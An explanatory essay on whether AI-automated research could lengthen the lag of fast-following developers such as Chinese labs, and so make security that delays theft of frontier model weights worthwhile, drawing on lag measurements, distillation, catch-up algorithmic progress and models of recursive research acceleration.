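# Whether AI-automated research would end fast-follower catch-up and make delaying model theft worthwhile

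## The argument and the terms it uses

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Training one takes a lot of money and computing power, but the product is a computer file. Anyone who copies that file and has enough suitable chips can run the model, so the companies and their governments worry that a rival state will steal it. Security against a well-funded state is expensive, slows research, and may only delay the theft. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how soon the rival could have built an equal model itself.

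So far rivals have managed that quickly. Chinese developers have stayed roughly six months behind the American leaders, by most recent estimates. Suppose a leader finishes a new model in January, and a rival state would steal it at once if nobody stood in the way. A security programme holds the thieves off until the following January. By July, however, the rival has trained a model just as good by its own work. The programme delayed the theft by twelve months and protected only six of them, because from July on the thieves had nothing left to gain. As a rule of thumb:

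months protected = the smaller of the theft delay and the time the rival needs to catch up

Better security does not help past that point. If the programme held out for two years, it would still protect six months.

The reply to this argument is that the six-month catch-up time could grow. Leading developers have begun to use their own models to do AI research. If that makes their research much faster, and if each better model speeds it up again, a rival without a stolen model might need two years to catch up instead of six months. Delaying theft by twelve months would then protect the developer's lead for all twelve months, and a stolen copy might be the rival's only way to stay competitive.

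### The terms

The *weights* of a model are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The American research organisation RAND (2024) singled them out for protection because they hold everything that an expensive training process produces. It cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, the word fragments that such models read and write. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, which is how the numbers fit together, but RAND considers that harder to keep secret than the weights, and an expert might infer it from them.

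*Theft delay* is the extra time that security adds before a determined attacker gets the weights. If attackers would have succeeded in the first month and now succeed in the ninth, the delay is eight months. RAND grades security by the attacker it should withstand. Level 1 suffices against amateurs, level 2 against professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 against criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 covers the routine operations of state intelligence services, and level 5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states, with budgets of up to $1 billion. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, adds a time limit to this scale. A developer meets a level if it has a 95% chance of defeating that class of attacker's attempt to take the weights in under two months.

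A *fast follower* reaches the leader's level some months later, at lower cost, by building on what the leader has shown or released. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides in the leader's slipstream and spends far less energy to keep the same speed. Part of the saving comes from buying training data and practice tasks later. Leading developers pay a premium for the newest material, and vendors often sell it more widely and far more cheaply some months later.

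*Lag* is the number of months since the leader was where the follower is now. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's best models in late 2026 scored about as well as American models had six and a half months earlier. The *capability gap* is the difference between their abilities on a single date. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports scores of 65 for the leading American public model and 47 for the leading Chinese one, a gap of 18 points, on an index that the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests.

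People often use "the lead" for both the lag and the gap, but one can grow while the other stays the same. Suppose two developers each double their research speed on reaching a certain grade of model, and the follower gets there six months after the leader. The follower then repeats the leader's progress six months late, so the lag stays at six months. But each developer now makes a year's worth of ordinary progress in six months, so the gap between them on any given date, measured in ordinary progress, has doubled. The lag itself grows only if the follower moves more slowly than the leader did at the same stage, perhaps because it has fewer chips or can no longer learn from the leader. The reply can therefore work in two ways, since a longer lag means more months for security to protect and a wider gap makes each protected month matter more.

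*Automated AI research* means AI systems doing some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) use a similar term for any use of AI that accelerates AI research and development, up to the point where AI systems drive the entire process. An employee of a frontier company told their workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone.

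The *research multiplier* measures such help as the number of months of ordinary algorithmic progress a developer makes in one month with AI. A team that makes a year's progress in four months has a multiplier of 3. Algorithmic progress means getting more out of the same chips, for instance reaching the same test score with half the computing power. Models also improve because developers buy more chips, but the multiplier doesn't apply to that part. If algorithms and chips each accounted for half of the progress, a multiplier of 3 would only double the overall pace (½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2).

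### Five claims

The case for delaying model theft on these grounds depends on all of the following claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. **Automation will speed up the leader's research substantially.** The participants in Toner and colleagues' workshop with strong views fell into two camps. Some expected rapid progress towards a high degree of automation, and others a slower climb that levels off much earlier. AI could write nearly all of a company's code and still leave the multiplier close to 1, if the researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

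2. **The speed-up compounds.** Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the loop: better models amount to a larger and faster research workforce, and that workforce builds still better models. Without the loop, a leader gets one step up in speed and the capability gap widens by a fixed factor. With it, the same six months contain more progress each time round. The 22 co-authors, some of them from OpenAI and Anthropic, call this pathway coherent and the evidence for it preliminary and sometimes mixed.

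3. **Diffusion will not make up the difference.** Diffusion is the spread of a leader's discoveries by any route other than theft of the weights. Researchers change employers. Rivals pay for access to a leader's released model and train their own on its answers, which the field calls distillation, and they could also set that released model to work on their own research. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a brief conversation is enough to convey some insights. A leader can respond by keeping its best models in house, though that does nothing about the conversations. Chan and colleagues, who take the loop seriously, still count diffusion among the things that could help to preserve checks on power.

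4. **Stolen weights would let a rival keep pace.** A thief who takes the weights in March has the leader's March model, and the leader goes on to build the next one. To keep up, the thief has to run the stolen model as a research workforce of its own, and that takes a great many chips. In *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader granted that China might steal such a model and thought it would probably still lack the computing power to compete.

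5. **The delay that security can achieve is long enough to matter.** The post that opened the same discussion held that China and several other states could steal the first models "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" almost immediately, by default. If that remains true after the companies have done what they can, there is no delay to value. Nor does "long enough" have an agreed measure. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States ought to be, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer.

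Someone who gave each of the five claims a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give all five together about a 17% chance. This calculation understates the case a little because it treats each claim as all or nothing. A multiplier of 2 with an eight-month delay would still support the argument, though less strongly than a multiplier of 10 with a two-year delay.

The practical consequences also depend on which claim fails. If diffusion keeps followers close, a rival has little need to steal, and money spent on delaying theft is largely wasted. If stolen weights are of little use without chips, limiting chip sales helps more than securing the weights. But if only the last claim fails, theft is as dangerous as the reply supposes and security does not solve the problem.

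### Where the claim comes from

The idea that a lead might compound is much older than today's AI companies. Its best-known application to the contest between the United States and China is a sentence by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, from the end of January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, and shares in the chip maker Nvidia had fallen by about 17% in response. Many people concluded that American limits on chip exports to China had failed.

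Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek had produced a model close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older, for much less money, and that this was roughly what the usual fall in costs would predict. DeepSeek's R1 essentially replicated OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o1. He wrote that several companies could do this for the moment because the method was new and small sums still bought large gains, but that this would soon end as everyone spent more.

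He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of chips, both it and the United States would have such systems. If not, only the United States and its allies would. He said it was unclear whether that situation would last, but saw "at least the possibility" that, since AI systems can eventually help to make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a paper on how to run a single large AI project safely, quotes this sentence as a hint that a developer could gain a competitive advantage by letting models improve themselves. Anthropic has since made the point with less hedging in its *2028* (2026), writing that an advantage in computing power compounds into "a durable lead".

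Amodei's argument was about chips and did not mention the theft of weights. Others made that connection, including Dean, who expected American companies to tighten their security once their lead could compound. But in Amodei's version the rival falls behind because it lacks chips, and a rival that lacks chips is also least able to use a stolen model. The shortage that supports the idea of a lasting lead therefore weakens the claim that stolen weights would let a rival keep pace. Both claims can hold only if the rival has enough chips to make real use of the stolen model but too few chips, or too little access to the leader's discoveries, to build an equal one.

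### The opposite view

People who think delaying theft isn't worthwhile argue that followers have stayed within months of the leaders without stealing their weights. Followers get models of a given capability a little later than the leaders do, so their research will speed up a little later too, and ideas will keep leaking. On this view, a theft saves the rival a few months at most, and a leader that slows its own work to prevent one gives up the lead it wanted to protect.

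In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage sets out much of this reasoning in order to answer it. He jokingly uses "security doomers" to mean people who think that AI systems cannot be protected from sophisticated states, or that protecting them would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He thinks their view is reasonable. When he wrote, no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main contest, and a measure that cut a company's research speed by, say, 50% would be untenable. The arithmetic supports this. A leader that works 10% slower for a year loses a little over one month of progress, but one that works 50% slower loses six months, enough to erase its lead if the follower keeps its own pace.

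Brundage would protect less, concentrating on the weights of the few most capable models, because most ideas will leak whatever a company does. The weight files are very large, and almost nobody who uses a model, even inside the company, needs direct access to them. Protecting them need not slow a company's research by anything close to half, so delaying theft would require less sacrifice. But the six-month ceiling would remain, and it depends on how followers manage to stay so close.

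## How followers keep pace without stealing

A company that wants to match the best American model without stealing it can read what the leaders publish, hire their former employees, and attempt difficult things that a leader has shown to work. It can also train its own model on the answers of a leader's model, or use that model as a research assistant. Each of these reduces the cost of building a frontier model, but the follower still has to get the chips, run many experiments and complete its own training run.

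### Papers, open models and people

Developers can learn methods from published papers, and they can take apart and build on open models, whose weights anyone may download. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, Anson Ho doubts that this favours followers very much. He points out that the leaders read the same papers and can copy DeepSeek's efficiency methods just as DeepSeek copies theirs.

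After reading a paper, followers still have to find out what works on their own data and chips. Ho points out that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more computing power on experiments than on the final training of their models. Even a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader keeps improving its own models.

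Researchers who change employers can take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. Some move from rich companies to poorer ones, for instance from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral. Others move the opposite way, and the leading companies pay more. According to Ho, a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. The American advantage may be shrinking, because more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China and, according to 80,000 Hours, more and more of them are staying there to work.

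### Knowing that it can be done

The blogger sriramk uses the four-minute mile to explain why the leading AI models are always so close together. Roger Bannister ran the first mile in under four minutes in 1954, and five more runners did it within two years. The follower learns only that a line of research works, but this lets it spend heavily on that research without fearing a dead end.

OpenAI showed its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, a tenth of its speculative figure for o1. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although its makers had published little about it. In both cases the followers had to work out the method for themselves. Sriramk notes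 that the leading companies draw on similar ideas and have comparable access to money and chips, so some of these followers may already have been close to the same result.

### Distillation

Companies train new models on answers from their own stronger models and from rivals' models. OpenAI distils its large models into cheaper "mini" versions. When people compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, they preferred GPT-5's only about 56% of the time.

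The best public evidence on how much ability distillation transfers comes from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. R1 scored 97.3% on a test of competition mathematics and 71.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A distilled model with nearly as many active parameters (the numbers a model uses for each token) scored 94.3% and 62.1%. The smallest, with about a twenty-fifth as many active parameters as R1, scored 83.9% in mathematics but only 33.8% in science. Distillation into a small model therefore preserves narrow skills much better than broad knowledge.

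Ho concludes that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar ability with several times less computing power, though he calls the evidence patchy. He doubts that it makes up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing. The follower still needs a model of reasonable size and has to train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its own successes and failures. This training requires practice environments as well as chips.

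Distilling a rival's model without permission doesn't require breaking into its systems, but American companies treat it as a form of theft. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its model Claude through about 16 million exchanges, and attributed roughly 13 million of them to MiniMax. In September it accused Alibaba of a further 151 million exchanges, aimed at software engineering and long tasks, and said that Xiaomi had harvested customers' coding sessions. These are Anthropic's own counts, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for tighter limits on their chips. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese developers reject the wider claim that distillation accounts for their progress.

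How much distillation shortens the lag is disputed. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the American companies' sixteenfold advantage in computing power should put them about 13 months ahead, and that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that gap, according to ChinaTalk. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so by this estimate each doubling adds about 3.25 months of lead, and distillation helps China as much as quadrupling its computing power would.

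If Chinese developers would be 13 months behind without any help, and distillation saves them 6.5 months, the remaining gap almost exactly matches the measured lag. But this leaves no room for gains from other channels. If they also benefit from cheaper second-hand data and proven methods, as ChinaTalk believes, then either distillation saves them less than 6.5 months or they would be more than 13 months behind without any help.

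Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, thinks training on a frontier model's output is a very efficient way to get a new model started on reasoning, but far from the main reason for Chinese progress. The newsletter Interconnects calls the focus on distillation a blind spot, because followers keep changing their methods and now rely heavily on practice environments that they buy late and cheaply.

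The leaders have begun to defend themselves, which may test these views. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who are harvesting answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers collect 90–99% less data as a result. OpenAI says its testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%. But Anthropic expects people to find ways round the defences. ChinaTalk points out that coding is also hard to protect, because customers have to see the code a model writes and the steps it takes, and a follower can check that code by running it.

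### The leader's model as an assistant

A follower can also use the leader's released model to write code, find errors or grade its own model's answers. This gives it some of the skilled labour that the leader's staff get from the same model. It doesn't get the leader's plans or results, and it still needs chips to run every experiment the released model helps write.

A follower also gets access to the leader's models later. scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Anthropic's employees could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced it, and even then only selected partners had access. So far the handicap seems modest. Ho calls leading companies' gains from their own models "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", though he expects this to change within a few years. Followers also have good tools of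 their own. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was among the best models at writing the low-level routines that let chips run AI experiments quickly.

### Why reaching a known level costs less

A leader has to run the failed experiments as well as the successful ones. A follower can skip some of the failures and use every improvement in methods and data that has appeared since the leader trained its model. The computing power needed to match a level of capability that someone has already reached falls each year, and researchers call this yearly fall *catch-up algorithmic progress*. It can be much faster than progress at the frontier, partly because a follower can train on the output of models stronger than the one it is trying to match.

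Estimates of how quickly the compute needed to reach a given AI capability falls differ widely. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho writes that it falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, estimates that it falls 16- to 60-fold each year.

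The MIRI analysis estimates how much the training computation needed to reach a given score on the Artificial Analysis index falls each year. For each score, it fits a line through the models that reached that score with less computation than any earlier model that had reached it, then averages the results across scores. One weighted average was a fall of 1.76 powers of ten, or just under 60 times, a year. For three of the middle scores, the fall was between 16 and 26 times a year.

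When the same post appeared on the forum LessWrong, one commenter thought 16 to 26 times was a reasonable, if slightly high, estimate of the fall in the cost of reaching a benchmark score. The commenter thought it overstated the fall in the cost of real ability, but that the common figure of 3 times a year was too low for catch-up. Estimates based only on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, leave out distillation and later training.

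The choice of rate matters a great deal. If the requirement falls by a factor *a* each year, then

computation needed after *t* months = original computation ÷ *a*^(*t*/12)

The table applies this to a model that the follower wants to match. The last column shows how long a follower must wait if it can use a tenth of the computation the leader used.

| Yearly fall | Saving after 6 months | Wait until a tenth is enough |
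|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.7 times | 25 months |
| 6 times (within Epoch AI's range) | 2.4 times | 15 months |
| 16 times | 4 times | 10 months |
| 60 times | 7.7 times | 7 months |

A lag of six or seven months therefore fits the top of MIRI's range if followers train with a tenth of the leader's computation. It fits a slower rate if the gap in computation is smaller or the follower's budget grows during the lag. DeepSeek's R1 is an extreme case, since a tenfold saving in about four months would amount to several hundredfold a year. That fits Amodei's point that the reasoning method was still new, and it is probably weak evidence of how quickly followers usually catch up.

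### Measurements of the lag

Researchers measure the lag with test scores. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. On several tests, R1 passed score thresholds that o1-preview had first passed on 12 September 2024, a lag of 4.3 months.

The researchers differ mainly in the scores they use. Epoch AI combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), estimating how hard each test is and giving every model the single ability score that best predicts its results. Its *Open-weight models* also gives scores for particular skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the hacking tests run by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which consist of 70 short tasks and several simulated computer networks that a model has to break into step by step.

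*How far behind are open models* (2026), by the developers of the coding test WeirdML, uses about 110 data points from 17 tests and separates public tests from those with private questions. The engineer Sebastian Raschka scores every model on the same early version of the Artificial Analysis index, according to a Japanese summary on HeadTopics.

| Measured by | Published | Comparison | Lag in months |
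|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open with closed models, ECI | 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open with closed models since January, ECI | 4 |
| WeirdML's developers | 2026 | Open with closed models, public tests | 4–6 |
| WeirdML's developers | 2026 | Open with closed models, private tests | 8–10 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open with closed models, hacking | 4–7 |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 with American models, Artificial Analysis index | about 1.5 |
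| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 with American models, ECI | 4.4–5.3 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open with closed models, hacking | 6–7 |
| 80,000 Hours | late 2026 | Chinese with American models, dozens of tests | 6.5 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models, fixed index | 2 at release |

Open models and Chinese models overlap, but some open models are American, and some Chinese developers keep their best models closed.

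### Why the measurements disagree

Companies release models every few weeks or months, so the measured lag depends on the date. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, it matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December, no newer open model had passed it, and the same comparison gave 93 days. Measuring on release day therefore shows the follower's lag at its shortest. To smooth this out, scaling01 also fitted trend lines through successive models, which raised Kimi K3's lag from 1.5 months to 2.9 on the Artificial Analysis index and to 6.1 on the ECI.

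The measured gap depends even more on the choice of test. On Raschka's fixed index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 in December, about 8% below Claude Fable 5.2's 368. On the current version of the same company's index, the 18-point gap between them is about 28%. Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) reported that its GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding security flaws, by 84.5% to 83.8%. On a test of turning such flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, according to figures quoted by the blog Noahpinion that nobody had independently verified.

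Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or by training on similar questions, which may be why the WeirdML team found a longer lag on private ones. But other errors can make the lag look longer than it is. Private testers often use outside firms to host the Chinese models, and a faulty set-up can lower the scores. Testers also tend to try more closed models than open ones, giving closed models more chances of a lucky early result.

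Benchmark ceilings make followers look closer than they are. Once a leader scores 97% on a test, its later improvement barely shows, while the follower can keep closing the gap. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap in scores between the US and China at a record low of 6% in July 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year (The Next Web, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*). By October the gap was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. These figures are differences in test scores, and a 3% difference can correspond to a lag of many months if models are already near the maximum score.

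Outside testers also cannot see models that companies have not released. ChinaTalk adds two months to the measured lag because American companies often hold back their best models, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Chinese developers might be holding models back too, and Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Americans would be foolish to assume they aren't.

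The usual measure of lag is also poorly suited to valuing a delay in theft, because it looks back from the follower's newest model, whereas a thief wants to know how long it would take to match the leader's newest one without stealing it. In July 2026 scaling01 estimated that the two fastest-improving Chinese developers would reach the level of Mythos Preview in late December, a little under nine months after its announcement and ten months after Anthropic's staff began using it. The estimate ranged from roughly six and a half to twelve and a half months after the announcement. By the usual measure, the same author put the lag in July at only about five months. If the forecast was right, delaying a theft of Mythos Preview until ten months after staff began using it would have preserved Anthropic's lead over those developers for all ten months.

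### The trend since 2023

Followers were much further behind in 2023 than they are now. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, it took more than a year for an open model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, to match GPT-4 on WeirdML's tests. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months on the ECI since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. When R1 came out at the start of 2025, the lag fell to about four months on many tests.

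Since then, whether the lag has grown or shrunk has depended on the skill tested. The WeirdML team found that the lag was shortest around R1 and has grown since on both public and private tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found the reverse on the Artificial Analysis index, where open models went from nearly ten months behind in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months behind.

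Coding explains much of the contradiction. By scaling01's count, coding and agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself, make up 58% of the weight in that index. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, a company blog post, found that the lag in coding had shrunk from 15 months to one or two. The lag grew moderately on most of the 18 tests in that analysis, and the average stayed just under five months throughout.

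AISI measured open models' lag in hacking at 6 to 10 months for models released in 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026. It warned that the newer result did not show whether open models would soon match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. Epoch AI's figure of 6 to 7 months in October suggests that the narrowing may not have lasted.

Across these measurements, the lag shrank sharply until early 2025 and has since stayed mostly between four and eight months, with coding as the main exception. The increase from three months to four on Epoch AI's index is too small to show a trend. Ho tentatively attributes the stability to the gap in computing power, which hasn't changed much either.

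Keeping pace may be getting harder. In late 2026 the American government limited Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries, and Zhipu AI reportedly postponed new models because it lacked chips. Tom's Hardware reported in November that the lag could grow to nine months if the defences against distillation also hold. Anthropic had argued in May that cutting off both chip access and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Because the chip restrictions and the distillation defences arrived so close together, we could not tell from a longer lag in 2027 which had caused it.

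## How automated research could make a lead grow

Automated research could lengthen the follower's lag by speeding up the leader, whereas cutting off chips and distillation would lengthen it by slowing the follower. A better model does research faster, which produces an even better model sooner. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work than the last. Progress keeps accelerating only if the AI workforce grows faster than the work each improvement requires.

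*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research non-profit Forethought, describes an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two months, its two papers have doubled the efficiency of AI software, so the same chips can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months to write the six, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

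If the second doubling instead requires three papers and the third requires four and a half, the first doubling still takes two months, but the second takes one and a half and the third just over one. If this pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, though physical limits would slow progress before then. The loop accelerates whenever each doubling requires less than twice as much work as the one before.

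### The growth equation

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces growth. Applied to AI, it looks like this:

monthly increase in *A* = *c* × *A*^(1−*b*) × *L*^*k*

*A* is software efficiency, or how much a developer gets out of the same chips. *L* is research labour, and *c* is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent *k* describes how well researchers work in parallel. At *k* = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. At *k* = 0.6 they make only about 1.5 times as much, because, as Chan and colleagues also point out, they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *b* describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

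growth rate of *A* = *c* × *L*^*k* ÷ *A*^*b*

With human researchers, *L* grows only as fast as a company can hire. Once AI systems do the research, a developer that doubles its software efficiency can run twice as many of them on the same chips. *L* then rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(*k*−*b*).

Suppose *k* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.5, and software becomes ten times as efficient. The developer now has ten times as much AI labour, which does research 10^0.6 ≈ 4 times as fast, but improvements are 10^0.5 ≈ 3.2 times as hard to find. The growth rate rises by about 26%. If *k* is only 0.35, the extra labour speeds research up only 2.2 times, too little to offset the added difficulty, and growth slows by about 29%. After three tenfold gains, a developer with *k* = 0.6 would be improving twice as fast as at the start, and one with *k* = 0.35 about a third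 as fast.

The ratio *k* ÷ *b* is the returns to research, *r*. The loop accelerates if *r* is above 1, and *r* is 1.2 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. How sharply the loop accelerates depends on *k* and *b* separately. With *k* = 1 and *b* = 0.83, *r* is again 1.2, but each tenfold gain raises the growth rate by nearly 50%.

Automation would also give a one-off jump in the speed of software progress, whatever the value of *r*. Forethought expects that a company with enough chips to train a frontier model could use them to run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and millions within a few years. It thinks software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and its ballpark guess is that with automation it would double every month or two. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but AI software still improves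 about 30-fold within a year. If *r* is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

These calculations assume that AI can do all of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways better software helps. It lets the same chips do more AI research, and it shrinks the share of research tasks that only humans can do. Research needs every task done, so if people still have to choose which experiments to run, adding more copies of a model that can't choose well will eventually leave the extra copies idle.

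### A wider gap or a longer lag

When the follower speeds up just as the leader did, six months late, only the gap grows. How wide the gap in software efficiency gets depends on how many doublings fit into those six months:

leader's advantage = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

| Software efficiency doubles every | Advantage over a follower six months behind |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
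| 3 months | 4 times |
| 2 months | 8 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

This is why Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers with similar technical skill could end up with models that differ greatly in what they can do. It also means that if research sped up, a steady six-month lag would be much less reassuring than it has been so far.

The advantage wouldn't necessarily last. If both developers follow Forethought's curve for *r* = 0.7 and the follower automates its research six months after the leader, the leader is about 14 times ahead at that point. Six months later, the leader's progress has slowed and it is only about three times ahead. Two years after the leader automated, its advantage is less than twofold. With *r* above 1, the advantage keeps growing until something else slows the leader down.

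The lag also grows if the follower's research doesn't speed up. Suppose the follower starts six months behind, the leader's multiplier rises to 3 and the follower's stays at 1. In six months the leader makes 18 months of ordinary progress and the follower makes six, which adds 12 months to the gap.

| Months since the leader sped up | Gap (months of ordinary progress) | Lag (calendar months) |
|---|---|---|
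| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 18 | 6 |
| 12 | 30 | 10 |
| 18 | 42 | 14 |

The lag stays at six months for the first half year, because the follower takes that long to reach the level the leader had when it sped up. The gap triples in that time, so anyone watching only the lag would miss the change.

The gap column also shows how long the follower would need, at its ordinary pace, to match the leader's newest model. Six months after the leader speeds up, the gap is 18 months, so delaying theft could protect a lead of up to 18 months instead of six. However, these figures count only algorithmic progress. If chips supply half of all progress, as in the earlier example, the leader's overall pace only doubles, and the gap grows by six months in the first half-year instead of 12.

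The lag would stop growing once the follower's multiplier caught up with the leader's. That could happen sooner if developers share what they discover.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) simulates three developers that share little with each other. The strongest starts exactly at the point where its self-improvement loop sustains itself, and the other two start below it. Their abilities diverge gradually as each builds new models. In another simulation, none of the three can sustain the loop alone, but they share improvements freely and accelerate as a group. The open group gets from broadly competent AI to much stronger AI in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for the closed group. Burtsev chose the parameters to compare mechanisms, so the years are not forecasts. But the comparison suggests that secrecy has a drawback for the leader, which loses the benefit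 of what others would have done with its discoveries.

Burtsev also finds a limit on how fast a small advantage can compound. A discovery speeds up research only after the developer has built it into a new model, so its effect can multiply only once per development cycle, however much research the developer does. If each gain leads to a further gain 1.5 times as large and a cycle takes six months, a small advantage can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year.

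### Estimates of *r*

We can estimate *r* before research is fully automated, because improvements also get harder for human researchers to find. If research effort grows steadily, *r* is roughly the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

Forethought relies mainly on an Epoch AI study of image recognition, which measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. The study's central estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Similar calculations gave 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing systems learn from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. For algorithms in general, efficiency rose by about 28% a year while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates rose by about 7%, which implies an *r* of 4. Eth and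 Davidson think this last figure deserves little weight.

Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these studies leave out. Better prompting, better fine-tuning and new abilities add to the measured gains, and each might raise *r* by up to a factor of two. This gives a best guess of 1 to 4, which they cut to between 0.5 and 2 for a developer with a fixed stock of chips, because the historical gains came while computing power was growing quickly. The adjustments are as large as the differences they are meant to settle, and none is based on direct measurement. The final range includes both loops that fizzle out and loops that accelerate sharply. They call an acceleration "at least decently likely" and say that nobody can be confident either way.

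Cunningham and colleagues, whose lead author works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. Their condition has three parts. A gain in software efficiency has to make models more capable, more capable models have to increase research effort, and the extra effort has to produce further gains in efficiency:

points of ability per efficiency gain × extra research effort per point × *r* > 1

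They put *r* at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. From Epoch AI's data they estimate that multiplying training computation by 2.7 (*e*, since the formula uses natural logarithms) adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and they assume that an equal gain in software efficiency does the same. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

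Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported working about four times as fast with Claude in 2026. A fourfold speed-up over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the 15% threshold, and the researchers think the staff probably overestimated their speed-up. The researchers conclude that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

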